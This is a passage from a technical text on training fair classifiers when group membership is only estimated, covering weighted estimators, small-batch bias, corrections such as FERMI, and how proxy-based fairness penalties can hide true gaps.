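Training can also reduce the penalty without changing any decisions. If everyone in group 0 has a score of 0.6 and everyone in group 1 a score of 0.4, the gap in scores is 0.2. Moving the scores to 0.51 and 0.49 cuts the gap to 0.02, but the bank still approves all of group 0 and none of group 1. Scaling every score down also shrinks the gap. Buyl and colleagues prevent this by dividing each group's average score by the overall average, so that only relative differences count.

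A steeper curve brings the scores closer to decisions. Let $r$ be the model's raw output, positive for people it would approve, and let the score be $\sigma(ar)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $a$ sets the steepness. For an applicant with $r=0.5$:

| Steepness $a$ | Score | Derivative of the score with respect to $r$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 0.993 | 0.066 |
| 50 | almost exactly 1 | less than 0.000000001 |

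At $a=50$ the score is practically a decision. Its gradient vanishes, as a decision's does, for everyone who is not extremely close to the threshold, so the developer has to compromise on the value of $a$.

Another approach compares the groups' whole score distributions, not just their averages. If the distributions match, the acceptance rates match at every threshold. Rychener, Taşkesen and Kuhn (2022), in *Metrizing Fairness*, judge a finished model by the Kolmogorov distance, which is the largest difference between the groups' acceptance rates at any threshold. In the example with equal averages of 0.48, this distance is 0.6. Because the Kolmogorov distance is awkward to optimise, during training they penalise a smoother measure, the energy distance, which is also zero only when the distributions are identical.

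### Whose score moves

The gradient of the weighted estimator shows which people the penalty affects. The stored probabilities do not depend on the parameters, so $\hat\Delta$ is simply a weighted sum of scores, and the derivative with respect to person $j$'s score is that person's weight:

$$\frac{\partial\hat\Delta}{\partial f_j}=\frac{b_j}{\sum_i b_i}-\frac{1-b_j}{\sum_i(1-b_i)}=\frac{b_j-\bar b}{n\,\bar b\,(1-\bar b)}$$

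Here $n$ is the number of people in the batch and $\bar b$ is their average membership probability. The second form follows from putting the two fractions over a common denominator. In a batch of 100 people with an average probability of 0.3, the two sums are 30 and 70. For a person with $b=0.8$, the derivative is $0.8/30-0.2/70$, or about +0.024. Other values are:

| Membership probability | Derivative of the estimated gap |
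|---|---|
| 1.0 | +0.033 |
| 0.8 | +0.024 |
| 0.3 | 0 |
| 0.2 | −0.005 |
| 0.0 | −0.014 |

If group 1 has the lower average score, the penalty raises the scores of people whose probability of being in group 1 is above the batch average and lowers the scores of those below it. It has no effect on the score of a person exactly at the average, whichever group they belong to. The penalty also doesn't depend on how creditworthy a person is. The derivatives add up to zero over the batch, so changing everyone's score by the same amount doesn't change the estimated gap.

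With real group records, every member of group 1 in this batch would have a derivative of +0.033. A member with a predicted probability of only 0.2 has −0.005 instead, so training pushes her score down even though it is meant to help her group. With BISG, this could happen to a Black applicant whose surname and address are more common among white people. The benefit goes mainly to people with a high predicted probability of belonging to the group, including some non-members.

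Suppose that $\lambda=5$ and the estimated gap is −0.2. The derivative of the penalty is then $2\lambda\hat\Delta=-2$ times the value in the table. For the person with $b=0.8$, this is about −0.048, so the penalty pushes the score up. If the person defaulted and currently has a score of 0.5, the prediction loss (cross-entropy) has a derivative of +0.02 and pushes the score down. The penalty is stronger, so gradient descent raises the score of someone who did not repay. For a defaulter with $b=0.2$, both parts of the loss push the score down.

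Everyone's score depends on the same parameters, so the optimiser cannot set each score separately. It adds up the individual effects, each multiplied by how strongly that person's score responds to the parameters. With a logistic score, the response to a change in the raw output is $f(1-f)$, which is 0.25 at a score of 0.5 and about 0.05 at 0.95. People near the threshold therefore influence the step much more than people with scores near 0 or 1.

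The estimated gap is also the covariance between membership probability and score, divided by $\bar b(1-\bar b)$. Covariance captures only a straight-line relationship. If equal numbers of people have probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, and their scores are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.7 respectively, the covariance is zero even though the people in the middle score far lower than everyone else. Buyl and colleagues raise this problem for people who describe themselves as partly male and partly female. This kind of penalty gives such a person half the influence of someone wholly in one group and does not detect discrimination aimed specifically at people in between.

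They also tested penalties that distinguish between people in the same group. For each batch, a projection penalty searches for the fair set of scores closest to the current ones and penalises the distance to it. Ten search steps were enough. The resulting gradient mainly lowers the high scores in a group whose average is too high and mainly raises the low scores in a group whose average is too low. On four datasets, projection penalties gave a better trade-off between accuracy and fairness than penalties on the gap itself, for both demographic parity and equal true positive rates. Projection penalties did badly when the goal was an equal repayment rate among the approved people in each group, and in most of those cases made both accuracy and fairness worse.

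### Estimators that need refitting

A person's membership probability doesn't depend on the model's decisions, so the weighted estimator can use the same stored probabilities throughout training and never needs the sixth step of the loop. The adjusted counts and SLD do need that step, because they rely on how members of each group look among accepted people and among rejected people, and the model determines who is accepted or rejected.

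Suppose a group predictor flags everyone who works part-time. There are 500 people in group 1, of whom 400 work part-time, and 500 in group 0, of whom 50 do. The predictor's true positive rate is 0.8 and its false positive rate is 0.1. The current model approves 50% of full-time workers and 10% of part-time workers, in both groups:

| | Group 1 | Group 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Approved full-time workers | 50 | 225 |
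| Approved part-time workers | 40 | 5 |
| Share of approved people whom the predictor flags | 44% | 2% |

Group 1 makes up 90 of the 320 approved people, or 28%. The predictor flags 45 of the 320, or 14%. Correcting this figure with the predictor's overall true and false positive rates gives $(0.14-0.1)/0.7$, or about 6%, which is even further from the true share. Using the rates among approved people, 44% and 2%, gives 28%. But those rates hold only for this model. If training leads to a model that approves 40% of everybody, the true positive rate among approved people goes back to 80%, and a correction fitted to the old model is wrong.

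The weighted estimator gives the right answer here without any refitting because the model's decision depends only on information that the predictor also has. The membership probability is 400/450 for part-time workers and 100/550 for full-time workers, and the sum of these probabilities over the approved people is exactly 90.

The same problem appeared on real data when Fabris and colleagues replaced their pair of quantifiers with a single one. The probabilistic adjusted count and SLD did worse, but the change made little difference to the weighted estimator. The single version was even slightly better when they shifted the auxiliary set and cut it to 1,000 people, probably because splitting so few people between two quantifiers leaves each with too little data. The pattern was the same on Adult, COMPAS and CreditCard.

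The developer can refit often without using much computing time by keeping the group predictor fixed and updating only the correction. Jaenich and colleagues did this for search results, and each update took a few milliseconds. At that speed, refitting two corrections at each of 10,000 training steps would take less than three minutes. The amount of data is a more serious limit. If $D_2$ contains 1,000 people, the model approves 20% of them and 30% of those belong to group 1, the true positive rate among approved people is estimated from 60 people.

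The corrected methods also need a smooth version. A developer could count an applicant with a score of 0.7 as 0.7 of an accepted person and 0.3 of a rejected one, in both $D_1$ and $D_2$. Every quantity in the probabilistic adjusted count then becomes a smooth function of the parameters. Holding the correction fixed between refreshes takes less compute, but the gradient then leaves out each step's effect on the correction, and the loss jumps at every refresh.

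Fabris and colleagues did not test any of this, and none of the training methods described below uses a quantifier to estimate group membership. Fabris and colleagues mention a system by Biswas and Mukherjee that uses a quantifier to help make a classifier fair, but that quantifier estimates how common good outcomes are within each group when outcomes are unknown, which is a different problem. SLD's success in audits is therefore not yet evidence that it would work as part of a loss.

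### Why small batches exaggerate the gap

Training usually processes a small batch of people at a time, because computing the gradient on the whole dataset at each step is slow. For the prediction loss this does no systematic harm. The average loss in a random batch is sometimes too high and sometimes too low, but it is right on average. The squared gap is too high on average, even when the group records are perfect:

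$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat\Delta^2\big]=\Delta^2+\mathrm{Var}\big(\hat\Delta\big)$$

Random errors in $\hat\Delta$ can have either sign, but their squares are always positive and so do not cancel out.

Suppose a batch of 64 people contains 8 members of group 1 and 56 of group 0, and the model approves half of each group. The true gap is zero, but the estimated gap has a variance of $0.25/8+0.25/56$, or about 0.036. The squared penalty would have this same value if the gap were 0.19. The table repeats the calculation for larger batches with the same proportions.

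| Batch size | Members of group 1 | Gap that a fair model appears to have |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 8 | 0.19 |
| 256 | 32 | 0.09 |
| 1,024 | 128 | 0.05 |
| 4,096 | 512 | 0.02 |

Scores usually vary less than yes-or-no decisions, so the problem is somewhat milder in training. If the scores in each group have a standard deviation of 0.25, half that of the decisions, the figures in the last column also halve.

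The excess affects the gradient because the variance depends on the model. If $v_1$ and $v_0$ are the variances of the scores within the two groups, the excess is $v_1/n_1+v_0/n_0$, and training can reduce it by making the scores within each group more alike. This lowers accuracy without bringing the groups closer together. The effect is strongest in the smaller group. With 8 people in group 1 and 56 in group 0, a given reduction in variance lowers the excess seven times as much in group 1 as in group 0, so training pushes the model to stop distinguishing between good and bad risks in group 1.

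Small batches also make individual steps unreliable. If the true gap is −0.10 and the estimate has a standard error of 0.19, the estimated gap has the wrong sign in about 30% of batches, and the penalty then pushes scores in the wrong direction. These mistakes slow training but, unlike the excess from the variance, they tend to cancel out over many batches.

A larger batch is the obvious remedy. Buyl and colleagues took a trained, unfair model and calculated one of their penalties on test data, first for all 39,133 people and then as an average over batches of various sizes. The average was too high for small batches and almost meaningless for very small ones, because some of those contained nobody from one of the groups. With batches of about 1,024 people or more, it closely matched the value for the full data. They used batches of 4,096 in all their experiments to be safe.

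The test used a model with a large gap, where a small overestimate is hard to notice. As training makes the model fairer, the same overestimate makes up a growing share of the penalty. By the calculation above, a batch of 1,024 can make a fair model appear to have a gap of about 5 points, so that batch size may be too small towards the end of training. Groups that make up only 1% or 2% of the population need even larger batches.

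### Correcting the bias

Rychener and colleagues proved that a batch overstates the penalty for a whole class of distances between score distributions, and they found a correction for some of them. Applied to the squared gap in average scores, it looks like this:

$$\widehat{\Delta^2}=\frac{\sum_{i\ne j\in G_1}f_if_j}{n_1(n_1-1)}+\frac{\sum_{i\ne j\in G_0}f_if_j}{n_0(n_0-1)}-2\bar f_1\bar f_0$$

$G_1$ and $G_0$ are the members of each group in the batch, and $\bar f_1$ and $\bar f_0$ are their average scores. Squaring an average multiplies each score by itself and by every other score. The products of a score with itself cause the excess, so the corrected formula leaves them out. The corrected estimate is right on average, although it can be negative in a particular batch.

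The formula requires at least two people from each group, and a batch of fixed size may not contain them. Rychener and colleagues therefore keep adding people until the batch reaches its target size and has two members of each group. A batch that runs over its target always ends with a member of the scarce group, so that group is over-represented in the prediction loss. They correct for this by counting the two members of the scarce group as one person in those batches. With both corrections, the gradient of the mixed loss is correct on average.

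Two experiments compared corrected and uncorrected training. The first was a simulated regression problem in which the relationship between features and outcomes changed after every 2,000 people. With batches of 4, uncorrected training stopped improving after about 500 people, while the test loss was still high. With batches of 50, it reached a lower loss but learned slowly. Corrected training with batches of 4 was fast and accurate.

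The second experiment used a dataset on drug use, with 1,413 people for training and 472 for testing. Without a penalty, the models were right at least 80% of the time and had a Kolmogorov distance of about 0.20. The uncorrected penalty reduced the distance considerably and accuracy slightly, but the results depended heavily on the batch size. The corrected penalty gave high accuracy and low unfairness, with nearly the same results for every batch size.

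Using the whole dataset at every step would also avoid the problem, but it takes much more time and memory. On COMPAS, a competing method that did this took 2,299 seconds to train a neural network, compared with 10 seconds for the corrected batches, and achieved almost the same trade-off between accuracy and fairness. On the larger Adult dataset, it ran out of memory. Very large batches, like those of Buyl and colleagues, require especially heavy computation when the penalty compares every pair of people, because doubling the batch size quadruples the number of pairs.

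Lowy, Baharlouei and colleagues (2021), in *A Stochastic Optimization Framework for Fair Risk Minimization*, solved the problem differently, with a method called FERMI. For the squared gap, the idea rests on a simple identity:

$$\Delta^2=\max_w\,\big(2w\Delta-w^2\big)$$

The maximum is at $w=\Delta$. For any fixed $w$, the expression in brackets is linear in $\Delta$, so a batch estimate of it is right on average as long as the estimate of $\Delta$ is. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the loss while adjusting $w$ to increase it, so $w$ in effect becomes a running estimate of the gap over many batches. The gradient of the penalty is then $2w\nabla\hat\Delta$ instead of $2\hat\Delta\nabla\hat\Delta$, so it no longer multiplies two random errors from the same batch.

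FERMI itself penalises a more general measure of dependence between decisions and groups, for which $w$ becomes a table of numbers. The measure allows for any number of groups and outcomes, and it is zero only if decisions and groups are independent. With two groups and two decisions it equals

$$\Delta^2\cdot\frac{p(1-p)}{\pi(1-\pi)}$$

where $p$ is group 1's share of the population and $\pi$ is the overall acceptance rate. To avoid errors from the changing composition of batches, FERMI calculates the groups' shares once, from the full dataset. Lowy and colleagues proved that under standard smoothness conditions the method converges for any batch size, even a single person. For a neural network this means convergence to a point where the gradient is nearly zero, which need not be the best possible model.

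In tests on the Adult dataset, logistic regression trained with FERMI had a better trade-off between accuracy and demographic parity than three competing methods at every batch size tested, from 1 to 64 people. With batches of 4, FERMI did almost as well as with the whole dataset. With batches of 1, none of the competitors beat a baseline that replaces a random fraction of the predictions with the most common answer.

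In another test, closer to the situation of a developer without group records, they deleted the recorded sex of a random 90% of the people in the training data. They then computed the fairness penalty on the remaining 3,000 or so people and the prediction loss on everyone, without using a group predictor. The results were only slightly worse than with complete records, while the competing methods were barely better than the crude baseline. A representative sample of a few thousand people can therefore be enough to train on directly, as it was for auditing. This depends on the records being missing at random, which may not be true of a voluntary survey.

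Baharlouei and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Dr. FERMI*, extended the method to populations that change after training. They were responding to findings that income classifiers trained to be fair in one US state became less fair and less accurate in others. Their version penalises the largest dependence within a chosen distance of the dependence measured in the training data, and it also converges for any batch size. Errors in group membership would alter the same measure, but they designed the method for population changes and assumed that the training records were correct.

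More recent penalties do not all include a correction for small batches. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer*, compare the groups' score distributions through the similarity of pairs of people:

$$\log\overline{K}_{11}+\log\overline{K}_{00}-2\log\overline{K}_{10}$$

$\overline{K}_{11}$ is the average similarity between two members of group 1, $\overline{K}_{00}$ is the same for group 0, and $\overline{K}_{10}$ is the average between the groups. If the groups have the same distribution, the three averages are equal and the penalty is zero. This measure is less sensitive to differences in scale than some alternatives, and Liu and colleagues report a more stable trade-off between accuracy and fairness on four tabular datasets and one image dataset. But their formula also pairs each person with themselves, and the similarity of these pairs is always the maximum.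 In a batch with 8 members of group 1, they make up one in eight of the pairs within the group. This makes the people in each group look more alike than they are, so the penalty is too large. Leaving out these pairs would help but would not remove the bias entirely, because the formula takes logarithms of the averages.

*MIFair* (Monnier, George and colleagues, 2026) penalises mutual information, a measure of how much a person's prediction reveals about their group. The penalty can handle combinations of attributes, such as race, sex and family status, which together divide the people in Adult into eight subgroups. *MIFair* estimates mutual information by adding up the model's output probabilities for each subgroup in the batch. Monnier and colleagues say that batches must be large and contain representative members of every subgroup, which is difficult in one of their datasets, CelebA, a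 collection of face photographs in which one subgroup is hundreds of times larger than another. Mutual information estimated this way from a small sample also tends to be too high, for much the same reason as the squared gap.

### Small batches without group records

FERMI, its extension, the correction in *Metrizing Fairness* and the two recent penalties all require the developer to know the group of each person who contributes to the penalty. A developer who has only the probability $b$ cannot check that a batch contains two members of each group or draw a fixed number from each. The formulas are still easy to adapt, because a person with $b=0.7$ can count as 0.7 of a member of group 1 and 0.3 of a member of group 0.

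For the weighted estimator, the developer can calculate the average probability $\bar b$ once from the whole training set and use it in every batch $B$:

$$\hat\Delta_B=\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{i\in B}\frac{(b_i-\bar b)\,f_i}{\bar b\,(1-\bar b)}$$

The estimated gap is an average over people, so its average over many random batches matches its value on the full training set. Squaring the batch estimate introduces bias, which can be removed by using FERMI's identity or by leaving out the products of each person's term with itself.

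The amount of noise depends on how informative the group predictor is. A convenient measure is

$$R=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(b)}{\bar b\,(1-\bar b)}$$

which is 1 if every probability is 0 or 1, and 0 if everyone has the same probability. The predictor in the earlier bank example, with probabilities of 0.79 and 0.095, has an $R$ of about 0.49. When scores and probabilities are unrelated, the standard error of the weighted estimator is $\sqrt R$ times what it would be with real groups. In the batch of 64 people, a predictor of that quality would reduce it from 0.19 to 0.13.

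This reduction is an advantage when the weighted estimator gives the right gap, as it does in the part-time example. If the predictor's errors are unrelated to the decision, as in the bank example, the estimator also shrinks the gap to $R$ times its true size, so a true gap of 0.20 looks like 0.10. Dividing the estimate by $R$ restores the gap but raises the standard error to 0.27, so the developer needs a batch about twice as large to match the precision of real group records.

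These corrections ensure that the average training step follows the gradient of the gap computed from $b$ on the full training set, but they do not correct wrong probabilities. If the computed gap differs from the true one, larger batches and unbiased gradients only make the optimiser follow the wrong gradient more accurately.

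## How a model can pass the estimate and still be unfair

The error in an estimated gap is fixed when an auditor evaluates a finished model, but during training it changes with the model's parameters. The optimiser adjusts those parameters to shrink the estimated gap, which it can do by making the model fairer or by making the estimate less accurate. The mixed loss rewards both equally.

### What the weighted estimate leaves out

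Elzayn, Black and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics with Probabilistic Protected Features*, derived the difference between the weighted estimate and the true gap in large samples:

$$\hat\Delta=\Delta-\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Cov}(f,s\mid b)\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(s)}$$

Here $f$ is the model's score or decision, $s$ is a person's real group and $b$ is the membership probability. Chen and colleagues' formula for a single group's acceptance rate has the same form.

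The proof starts from the true gap, which equals $\mathrm{Cov}(f,s)/\mathrm{Var}(s)$ because $s$ is either 0 or 1. The weighted estimate equals $\mathrm{Cov}(f,b)$ divided by $\bar b(1-\bar b)$. If $b$ is calibrated, its average is group 1's share of the population, so the two denominators are equal and the true gap minus the estimate is $\mathrm{Cov}(f,s-b)/\mathrm{Var}(s)$. Calibration also means that $s-b$ averages zero among people with the same $b$, so differences between people with different values of $b$ contribute nothing to the numerator. It therefore equals the covariance of $f$ and $s$ among people with the same $b$, averaged over the population.

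That covariance is $b(1-b)$ times $\delta(b)$, the gap between the two groups among people whose probability is $b$. The identity can therefore be written as

$$\Delta-\hat\Delta=\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[b(1-b)\,\delta(b)\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(s)}$$

The right-hand side is the hidden gap. People with a probability near 0.5 contribute most to it, and people whose group is certain contribute nothing. Since $\delta(b)$ lies between −1 and 1, the hidden gap cannot exceed $1-R$, where $R$ is the previous section's measure of how informative the predictor is. The bank's predictor has an $R$ of 0.49, so the limit is 51 percentage points, which is too high to be reassuring.

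The identity also holds for true positive rates if every quantity refers only to people who would repay. The probabilities must then be calibrated among those people, and BISG probabilities that are calibrated across all applicants may not be.

### Two neighbourhoods with equal approval rates

Suppose that two neighbourhoods have 100 applicants each. Group 1 makes up 80% of the first and 20% of the second, and the group predictor knows only the address, so $b$ is 0.8 or 0.2. A model approves 50 people in each neighbourhood:

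| Approved | Group 1 | Group 0 | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| First neighbourhood | 34 of 80 (42.5%) | 16 of 20 (80%) | 50 of 100 |
| Second neighbourhood | 6 of 20 (30%) | 44 of 80 (55%) | 50 of 100 |
| Both | 40 of 100 (40%) | 60 of 100 (60%) | 100 of 200 |

The weighted estimator assigns $0.8\times50+0.2\times50=50$ approvals among 100 members to group 1, and the same number to group 0. The estimated gap is zero, but the true gap is −20 points.

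The identity accounts for the whole difference. In the first neighbourhood, 34% of residents are approved members of group 1. If approval were unrelated to group, the figure would be $0.5\times0.8$, or 40%, so the covariance is −0.06. In the second it is $0.06-0.5\times0.2=-0.04$. The average is −0.05, the variance of group membership is $0.5\times0.5=0.25$, and the estimate should be

$$-0.20-\frac{-0.05}{0.25}=0$$

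Other ways of distributing the 50 approvals in each neighbourhood could hide a larger gap. If the model approved 30 members of group 1 and all 20 members of group 0 in the first neighbourhood, and only members of group 0 in the second, the true approval rates would be 30% for group 1 and 70% for group 0. The estimated gap would still be zero.

Labelling people by neighbourhood does not help, because the approval rate is 50% in both neighbourhoods. An adjusted count helps only if the auditor measures the predictor's error rates separately for the people the current model accepts and the people it rejects, as in the part-time example.

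### How training can widen the hidden gap

Suppose that the bank's first model used only the address. It approved 40% of applicants in the first neighbourhood and 60% in the second. Overall, group 1's acceptance rate was 44% and group 0's was 56%. There was no gap between the groups within either neighbourhood for the estimator to miss, so it correctly gave an overall gap of −12 points.

The bank then adds a fairness penalty and lets the model use more features. The penalty increases the training loss when the model treats the neighbourhoods differently, so training shifts weight to other features that predict repayment, such as length of credit history. If members of group 0 have longer histories in both neighbourhoods, training can produce the model in the table. The estimated gap has shrunk from −12 points to zero, but the true gap has grown from −12 to −20.

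Nothing prevents this, because the penalty acts on scores according to $b$ alone and so treats everyone in a neighbourhood alike. The penalty pushes the model to approve more people in the first neighbourhood, and the prediction loss determines which people. If the members of group 0 who live there appear to be better risks, they are approved first. Raising the fairness weight does not help, because it only increases the pressure on the part of the gap that the estimator can detect.

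Training on the estimate can also reduce the true gap. For example, a model might approve 18 of 80 people in group 1 and 12 of 20 in group 2 in the first neighbourhood, and 10 of 20 and 60 of 80 in the second. Its true gap is −44 points and its estimated gap is −24. If training turns it into the model in the table, both gaps shrink by 24 points because the hidden gap stays at −20. The true gap is then −20 points, but the bank cannot see it because the estimated gap is zero.

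Sometimes the hidden gap has the opposite sign. In an earlier example, a lender favoured group 1 within each neighbourhood, so the weighted estimate was −18 points when the true gap was −10. If training brought that estimate to zero without changing the differences within neighbourhoods, group 1 would be ahead by 8 points.

A bank with a representative auxiliary set can check for a hidden gap by computing the model's true gap there, but the result is imprecise. With 300 members of group 1, 700 of group 0, and acceptance rates near 50%, the gap's standard error is about 3.5 points. A bank that checks many models and keeps the one with the smallest gap will also tend to pick a model whose gap is smaller on those 1,000 people than in the population.

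### When a zero estimate does mean a zero gap

If $b$ is the exact probability of membership given every feature that the model uses, the covariance is zero and the failure cannot happen. This holds for every model that uses those features, and therefore at every step of training. It is also enough for the predictor's errors, $s-b$, to be uncorrelated with the scores of the models that training can reach, which is a weaker condition related to multiaccuracy.

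A zero estimate is also reliable when the predictor's information is unrelated to the model's scores within each group. Suppose a predictor uses only surnames, a model uses only income and debts, and surnames are unrelated to income and debts among people of the same race. The weighted estimate is then $R$ times the true gap, as in the earlier bank example, so it reaches zero only when the true gap does. The bank only needs to set a stricter limit on the estimate. If $R$ is 0.49, the estimated gap must stay within about 2 points to keep the true gap within 4.

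Most real cases lie between these two. BISG uses surname and address, while a credit model may use address or related features, along with many others that BISG doesn't use. The estimate then captures some of the model's unfairness and misses the rest, and training can change what share it misses.

Calibration alone does not prevent the problem. If half the population belongs to group 1, a predictor that gives everyone a 0.5 probability of belonging to it is perfectly calibrated, but with this predictor every model has an estimated gap of zero.

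An unfair model can also pass the estimate when the predictor is poorly calibrated, even if the model uses no features that the predictor lacks. Suppose the predictor gives residents of three neighbourhoods, each with 100 people, probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 of being in group 1. The first and last match the real shares, but only 35% of the middle neighbourhood is in group 1. A model approves 90% of people in the middle neighbourhood and 30% in the other two, regardless of group. The estimated gap is zero because the estimator assigns half of the middle neighbourhood's approvals to each group. The true acceptance rates are about 46% for group 1 and 54% for group 0.

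Elzayn and colleagues suggest recalibrating the predictor, for example by regressing real group membership on $b$ in the labelled data and using the fitted values in place of $b$. They found that small calibration errors did little harm in their experiments. Recalibration fixes the problem in the middle neighbourhood in this example, but it cannot reveal differences between people who have the same $b$.

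### Training on guessed labels

Developers often replace the probabilities with each person's most likely group. In *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression*, Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues (2026) used two counterexamples to prove that this can fail even if the probabilities are exact and the model uses no other information. They regard the result as folklore but included a proof because they could not find a published one.

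In the first, two equally large groups have a single feature $x$ between 0 and 1, which is also the outcome to predict:

| Range of $x$ | Share of group 1 | Share of group 0 | Most likely group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 80% | none | 1 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | none | 60% | 0 |
| 0.75 to 1 | 20% | 40% | 0 |

People are spread evenly within each range. The most accurate prediction that treats the guessed groups equally is $x+0.3$ for people up to 0.5 and $x-0.2$ for everyone else. Both guessed groups then have predictions spread evenly from 0.3 to 0.8. But 40% of real group 1 have a prediction below 0.55, compared with 60% of real group 0. If a bank approved everyone above 0.55, the guessed groups would have equal acceptance rates, but the real groups' rates would differ by 20 percentage points.

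The mistake comes from labeling everyone in the top range as group 0, although a third of them belong to group 1. The weighted estimator uses probabilities instead of labels, so it counts each person in that range as one third of a member of group 1 and gives the correct figures of 40% and 60%.

In the other counterexample, the model takes a person's group as an input when it makes a prediction. The values of $x$ are spread evenly from 0 to 1 in group 1 and from 0.5 to 1 in group 0. The fair model predicts $0.75x+0.25$ for group 1 and $1.5x-0.5$ for group 0, so half of each group gets a prediction above 0.625. If the developer supplies the most likely group instead of the real one, everyone with $x$ above 0.5 gets the formula for group 0. Only 25% of group 1 then gets a prediction above 0.625, while group 0 stays at 50%.

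Generali Lince and colleagues also tested whether this substitution could correct a finished model. On simulated data, the gap between the groups' predictions remained, and on records of crime in 1,994 US communities, the substitution gave a poor trade-off between accuracy and fairness. Their own method, which uses the membership probabilities instead of labels, aligned the two groups' predictions in the simulation.

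Elzayn and colleagues used guessed race labels to train a logistic regression that predicted whether Florida voters would turn out. They labelled voters as Black if their predicted probability of being Black was above 0.5, and limited the gap between the guessed groups. On new data, the true gap was always larger than with their own method, which also used 1,500 real race records. The model trained on guessed labels was at least as accurate. The labels were 89% accurate overall but identified only a third of the Black voters. The experiment does not separate the harm caused by poor labels from any further harm caused by optimising against them.

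### Errors that shrink and inflate the same gap

Insurance prices show why a developer cannot correct the estimate just by multiplying it by a constant. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* linked about 1.85 million North Carolina voters, who had reported their race, to average car insurance premiums for their postcode, age and sex. A predictor then used names and addresses to assign each voter the most likely race. It labelled 140,072 of the 433,825 Black voters as white and 82,036 white voters as Black.

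The table shows how many more dollars per month each group paid than white voters. The middle column compares the guessed groups after replacing each person's premium with the average for their reported race, so it isolates the effect of mixing people of different reported races in the same guessed group.

| | Reported race | Mixing alone | Guessed race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 2.66 | 1.71 | 3.42 |
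| Hispanic | 3.55 | 2.52 | 3.32 |
| Asian | 2.04 | 1.68 | 1.77 |

With guessed race, the Black–white gap grew to $3.42 because both the predictor's mistakes and the premiums were related to where people lived. If the mislabelled voters had been typical of their race, the gap would have shrunk to $1.71. Adjusting for age, sex and local economic conditions reduced the discrepancy between the guessed-race and reported-race results but did not remove it. After adjustment, the gap was $2.27 with guessed race and $1.74 with reported race.

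The study concerns audits of prices that nobody had optimised against the guesses, but its two effects also matter for training. How much mixing shrinks a gap depends mostly on the labels, while the inflation depends on how prices vary with location. If an insurer trained a model to reduce the guessed gap, the training would change that variation, so a conversion factor measured on the old prices would no longer apply.

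### Correcting the estimate with three weak predictors

In *Weak Proxies are Sufficient and Preferable for Fairness with Missing Sensitive Attributes*, Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2022) predicted the race of defendants in COMPAS from their surnames. Using these predictions, they estimated a demographic disparity of about 0.02 for models whose true disparity was above 0.10. The predictions also made random forests look fairer than decision trees, when the opposite was true. The researchers had trained these models without a fairness penalty, so the error did not come from optimising against the estimate.

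They proved a limit on such errors, with one part that depends on the true gap and another that does not. If the predictor's mistakes are unrelated to the decision within each real group, only the first part remains:

$$|\hat\Delta-\Delta|\le(\alpha+\beta)\,|\Delta|$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the fractions of mislabelled people in the two guessed groups, as in the result of Lamy and colleagues. The first part of the error disappears as the model becomes fair. The other part depends on the average acceptance rate and on how much the predictor's error rates vary with the decision, so it can remain when the true gap is zero. In the example with two neighbourhoods, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 0.2, and the first part alone would allow an error of only 8 points. The actual error is 20 points because the model's decisions are related to the predictor's mistakes.

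Zhu and colleagues advise trusting raw guesses only if the predictor is accurate and the true gap is small. The second condition is hard to apply in training, because a developer who sees a small estimated gap doesn't yet know whether the true gap is small.

Their correction is an adjusted count with separate error rates for accepted and rejected people. What is new is that they estimate those rates without any real group records, by comparing three predictors. Suppose that each predictor flags 40% of accepted people as group 1, that any given pair agrees on flagging 22%, and that all three flag 14.2%. If $p$ is group 1's real share, and $t$ and $u$ are the predictors' true and false positive rates, then

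$$pt+(1-p)u=0.40$$
$$pt^2+(1-p)u^2=0.22$$
$$pt^3+(1-p)u^3=0.142$$

The solution is $p=0.4$, $t=0.7$ and $u=0.2$, assuming the predictors are better than chance. The method requires the three predictors to have the same error rates and to make independent mistakes within each real group. The second requirement is hard to meet because predictors that all use names tend to be wrong about the same people. Their agreement then makes them look more accurate than they are.

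On COMPAS, the researchers audited seven models using three such name classifiers, which had an average accuracy of 69%. The models' true gaps ranged from 0.20 to 0.26, and the table gives the error as a percentage of the true gap.

| Estimator | Range across seven models |
|---|---|
| Raw guesses | 41% to 51% |
| Weighted | 58% to 67% |
| Corrected, separate error rates for each decision | 15% to 45% |
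| Corrected, one set of error rates | 11% to 31% |

The theory calls for separate rates, but using one set for everyone worked better, probably because each estimate used more data. Even then, the corrected gap was too small for all seven models, as would happen if the classifiers shared mistakes.

Zhu and colleagues prefer weak predictors partly because an accurate one reveals people's race or sex without their consent. Randomly reversing 40% of a predictor's guesses ensures that no guess is more than 1.5 times as likely for a member of one group as for a member of the other. They tried this on CelebA, where the task was to recognise smiles and the groups were men and women. When the guesses were 58% accurate, correcting the estimated gap between the groups with a single set of error rates reduced its error from 78% of the true gap to 9%. When the guesses were 82% accurate, the same correction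 raised the error from 7% to 21%.

Using separate rates worked well in some of these tests, but in one it produced an error larger than the true gap. Very weak predictors make such failures more likely. At 58% accuracy, the true positive rate is only about 0.17 higher than the false positive rate, so the correction multiplies any error in the flagged share by about six.

They also used the correction in training, with a constraint that the estimated gap be zero. They used the version with separate error rates and tried it with six ways of measuring the similarity of faces, which they needed to simulate the second and third predictors from the first. The results on test images were:

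| Group information | True gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Raw guesses | 0.058 | 84.2% |
| Corrected guesses | 0.015 to 0.045 | 84.7% to 86.0% |
| Real groups | 0.021 | 86.5% |

This is direct evidence that a better estimator can make a trained model fairer, but the conditions were favourable because the researchers had weakened the guesses with random noise, which is unrelated to the decision. They also give no result for training without a constraint, so it is unclear whether training with the raw guesses reduced the gap at all. With random noise, an estimate of zero would imply a gap of nearly zero, but the true gap can be larger than a small estimate suggests. If noise shrinks gaps to a sixth of their size, a true gap of 0.058 is estimated as about 0.01.

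### Why unrelated groups sometimes helped

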